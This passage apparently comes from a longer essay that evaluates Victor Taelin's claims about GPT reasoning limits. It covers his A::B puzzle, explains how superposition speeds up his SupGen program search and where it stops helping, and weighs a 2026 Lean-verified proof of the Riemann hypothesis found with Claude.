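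These models also date from early 2025. If GPT-5's later error rate in the addition experiments by Sinha and colleagues carried over to A::B, the model would routinely solve even the worst 20-token instance. Taelin's forecast is almost certainly wrong, because a transformer can in theory solve the puzzle at this length, the 2024 winner already came close, and later models make far fewer errors and have far more room to work.

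Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on A::B and nine other algorithmic tasks. Its accuracy rose from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry, neither of which was in the training. Some of the gain may come from better habits in setting out answers, and it is unknown how much is due to A::B itself. Still, training on A::B and nine similar tasks helped a GPT with problems of a different kind, whereas Taelin had presented the puzzle as proof that GPTs can't reason beyond what they were trained on.

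## 2024 to 2026: Taelin's later views on language models, program synthesis and AGI

In his post about the puzzle, Taelin had urged people to look for new algorithms before spending trillions of dollars on another GPT. By early August 2024, four months later, he had proposed one in *Accelerating Discrete Program Search with SUP Nodes*, a public note with code. He described it as "an alternative to LLMs, GPTs, NNs" (NNs are neural networks) that also writes programs. He later developed the idea into a tool called SupGen, also known as NeoGen.

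The approach is a kind of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or fits examples. In its simplest form, the computer lists possible programs, runs each one on the examples and stops when one fits them all. Taelin noted that this was among the top methods on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that are hard to solve by memorisation, on which language models did badly at the time. He had planned to use Bend to run the search in parallel on far more hardware than anyone had tried. While writing the code, he found a mechanism he liked better and asked, "why parallelize when we can share?"

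### Running many programs at once

The mechanism is superposition, which here means one value that stands for two alternatives and is unrelated to quantum physics. HVM represents a superposition with the duplicator node of interaction combinators, placed where a value would normally go. When a program calls the superposed function `{f g}`, the call and the duplicator pass through each other. f and g each get a copy of the argument, and the result is a superposition of their two answers.

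This saves the most work when the superposition sits deep inside a program, because everything outside it runs once for both alternatives. A search over the functions that take one bit and return one bit shows how. There are four of them:

| Function | f(0) | f(1) |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy | 0 | 1 |
| flip | 1 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the wanted function has to pass two tests, f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Running both tests on all four candidates takes eight calls. Alternatively, one superposed function can stand for all four. It contains two choices, labelled a and b:

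```
f(0) = {0 1}a
f(1) = {0 1}b

test 1    {0 1}a = 1    →   {fail pass}a
test 2    {0 1}b = 0    →   {pass fail}b
both                    →   {fail {pass fail}b}a
```

This takes two calls. The only "pass" in the last line comes from the second option of a and the first option of b, so f(0) is 1 and f(1) is 0, which is the flip function. Under the first option of a, the computer rejects "always 0" and "copy" together without evaluating b, because both fail the first test.

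The labels keep the choices consistent. If a third test also used f(0), its result would also have the label a, and the two results would pair up option by option, because a function has only one value of f(0). Results with different labels combine in every possible way. A::B follows the same pattern.

The last step, which Taelin calls collapsing, extracts a single program from the superposition. He wrote that this was the final obstacle and that he solved it on the day he posted. His code keeps unexplored choices in a queue ordered by label. Choices near the top of a program have the smallest labels, so the computer examines them first.

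The reduction is much larger for functions on three bits. There are 256 such functions and eight possible inputs, so testing them all separately takes up to 2,048 comparisons, while the superposed version needs 16. But this is the best possible case. Each test settles exactly one choice, so anyone could read the answer directly from the tests without searching, which is rarely possible with real programs.

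### A speedup of about 330 times

Taelin tried the method on a small language for functions that turn one string of bits into another. It has five building blocks: write a 0, write a 1, branch on the next bit, start again on the rest of the string, and return the rest unchanged. The target function reads bits in pairs and writes 10 if the two bits differ or 01 if they are the same. The search gets only two examples, each ten bits long.

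The solution in Taelin's code uses 15 blocks, and the language has about 215 million programs of that length. His Haskell version, which tries candidates separately, took about 2.8 seconds to find an answer. HVM took 0.0085 seconds, about 330 times faster.

He also wrote that he could now complete in under a million interactions a search that would otherwise take trillions, but the figure he measured was the 330-fold one. The trillions can't describe the Haskell run, because no ordinary processor does trillions of steps in three seconds.

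It's a real gain, but the target suits the method almost as well as the three-bit functions do. After reading two bits, the program is in one of four branches, each containing three blocks. There are 12 ways to fill each branch, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 ways to fill all four. But the examples test the branches largely independently, so a search that shares work can solve them one at a time, in roughly 4 × 12 = 48 trials.

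The Haskell program may also have been a weak baseline. Taelin asked readers whether he was doing something wrong and whether they could make it faster without changing the algorithm. LiamGoodacre got "a bit of a speed up" by restructuring the code. Another reader, AHartNtkn, raised the more serious problem that Haskell researchers had already published better ways of handling many alternatives, which seemed to cover much of what superposition does. Comparing HVM with those methods would show what HVM itself contributes.

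### Do the candidates still multiply?

The standard objection to this kind of search is much older than SupGen. As *synthesizing loop free programs* (2020) explains, the number of programs grows exponentially with their size, so listing them all doesn't scale. Researchers have made progress by discarding large groups of candidates early, using fast solvers for logical constraints, and sometimes looking only for restricted kinds of program.

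Taelin granted the point. He called plain enumeration "dumb, exponential and computationally prohibitive" and said that ARC-AGI's creators had wanted to motivate something better. But he argued that the candidates are repetitive rather than random. Most of them share large parts with millions of others, so a computer that did each shared computation only once might get through them much faster.

How much superposition helps depends on the problem. Suppose the task is to choose some of 30 numbers so that they add up to a given total. There are 2³⁰ possible selections, about a billion, and working through 30 numbers for each takes about 32 billion steps. With superposition, selections that begin the same way share the beginning of their sum, which reduces the work to about 2 billion steps. That is 15 times faster, but adding ten more numbers would still make the job about a thousand times longer.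 The method that worked on the bit functions fails here because no test can rule out a choice until all the other choices have been made.

Most computer scientists doubt that any method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and superposition gives no reason to think otherwise. Its usefulness for programming therefore depends on which sort of problem real programs resemble. Long programs usually compute one result and then use it to compute another, and a test of the final output reveals little about any one step. In that respect they look more like the sum than the bit functions, though most real tasks are probably somewhere in between.

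If sharing only speeds up the search by a fixed factor, the search can reach only slightly larger programs. In Taelin's language, each extra block eventually multiplies the number of programs by about 4.8, so a 330-fold speedup would allow fewer than four more blocks in the same time. Parallel hardware also gives at most a fixed speedup, and all 32,768 threads of the graphics card on which Taelin tested HVM2 would allow fewer than seven more.

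Taelin claimed more than a fixed-factor speedup, and one timing can't show whether he was right. Testing the method on a series of increasingly hard targets would help, and a reader of his note suggested such a series. In a game where each player's move is 0 or 1, the search would look for the function that takes a player's complete strategy and the history of play and returns the next move. The input is 6 bits long after one round, 20 after two and 70 after three, so the running times would show how the method scales. The reader expected the search either to overfit the examples or to take far too long. Taelin liked the idea and said he would bookmark it.

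### SupGen and the plan to beat language models

Taelin showed SupGen in a video in January 2025. Rute (2025) described it as a symbolic theorem prover in *SupGen*, a thread on the forum of the proof language Lean. A tool that finds programs can also prove theorems because, in languages like Lean and Taelin's own Kind, a type can state a theorem, and any program of that type is a proof of it. SupGen represents an unknown part of a program as a superposition of all possible terms of the right type and discards the ones that fail the type checker. Taelin said that its ability to prove theorems came about "almost by accident".

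Taelin joined the thread, as Victor Maia, to explain that SupGen's speed came from sharing, not from running in parallel. Chase Norman, who was building a similar tool called Canonical, pointed out on the same forum, in Gridiron Player's *Automated Math Prove Synthesizer without Deep Learning* (2025), that parallel computing can help only by a factor of the number of cores. That limit doesn't apply to sharing. Norman also said that SupGen was not yet at Canonical's level in generating proofs. Taelin expected it to overtake Canonical by a wide margin, but asked people to wait for a paper before holding him to that.

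Rute thought that SupGen alone would have limited uses, because it had no way to pick out the relevant theorems from a large library. Mathematicians build on earlier results, and a proof that starts from the axioms can be more than exponentially longer. Taelin replied that the whole library could go into a superposition and the search would select from it. He also expected to beat language models this way. SupGen would gradually learn its own library of useful definitions and theorems, which would serve the same purpose as the trained network in an LLM.

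The idea is attractive because a person could read such a library and check every entry. But Taelin said that the learning part did not exist yet. The search would also still be exponential. With 1,000 theorems to choose from, there are 10¹⁵ ways to apply five in a row, and sharing helps only if most of the bad sequences fail early. Abdalrhman Mohamed made a related point in the thread, saying that automatic provers tend to do poorly when given many useless theorems. A language model has an advantage here because its training lets it estimate which theorems are likely to be relevant before it tries any.

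At the time, SupGen could find only linear programs, in which each variable appears at most once, so it couldn't directly produce a function like x × x. It also handled repetition only through folds, which process a piece of data from one end to the other in a fixed pattern. Taelin said it was considerably faster than the best existing tools for finding programs from examples, but he had compared it only with tools that don't use language models.

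Taelin predicted that SupGen with learning added would outperform LLMs, but he gave no date and didn't say at which tasks, so there is little in the prediction that anyone could score. It isn't an AGI forecast, and it is far from an argument that program search leads to AGI.

Rute called Taelin "a good salesman" and complained that posts on X about the existing tool were hard to evaluate without a technical report. Taelin said that a paper and benchmarks would come but would take a while. On 1 February 2025 another forum member, Alex Meiburg, expressed regret that SupGen would not be open source. After the demonstration, the reader who had proposed the game benchmark suggested a second one on the page of the 2024 note. SupGen would get the first ten terms of a number sequence and have to predict the next five. Taelin answered that he had missed the suggestions and would investigate and report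 back. The page was last active in December 2025. By the middle of 2026 his public work included the new compiler for Bend.

A commenter on LightMachine's *Show HN*, a post announcing SupGen on the technology forum Hacker News, summarised the demonstration video. According to this rather garbled summary, the speaker hoped that SupGen would one day write entire games unaided and help to settle famous open questions like the Riemann hypothesis.

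### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

The proof is a library of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

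It is hard to think of a clearer counterexample to Taelin's April 2024 claims about new science and hard theorems. Someone could defend him in three ways.

One is that a human did the creative part. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which Alpöge describes wanting to combine two quite different ideas that were present in a simpler setting, and steering the work to the right analogous situation. From there, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the approach alone. But this does little to support Taelin's argument that GPTs would fail at the long chain of reasoning, because Claude was strongest there by Alpöge's account.

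The second reply is that Claude had help from software. Taelin's contest allowed only a single call, which would have excluded months of joint work, and banned code, which would have excluded a proof checker. Under the simple formula for compounding errors, Claude would need an error rate of about one in 25 million per line to have an even chance of getting 17 million lines right. A line of Lean isn't exactly one step of reasoning, but no model is likely to be that reliable. A model with a checker doesn't have to be, because the checker rejects faulty lines and the model can try again.

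Using Lean doesn't make it cheating. Taelin objected that Wolfram Alpha would only give GPTs ready-made solutions, but Lean contained no solution to the Riemann hypothesis. It can check whether an argument is valid, but someone or something still has to come up with the argument. Human scientists also rely on instruments and colleagues to catch their mistakes, and their work still counts as science. Taelin's claim about new science didn't rule out tools, either.

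The last reply is that Claude may have changed so much since 2024 that it is no longer a GPT. Outsiders can't rule that out, but it would be a strange defense of the claim, since Taelin accepted Claude 3 Opus as a GPT without knowing its design either.

Taelin was far from alone in underestimating AI progress, though his mistake was of a different kind because he had said "never" rather than predicting too late a date. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who noted that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. They were wrong by about nine years, even though they had far more evidence than Taelin had in 2024.

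The proof does support Taelin's older work on proof languages. Without such a language, trusting 17 million lines from a language model would have taken far longer than a day. Lean checked the proof, as he might have hoped, but a language model searched for it, and he had wanted to give that task to something other than a GPT.
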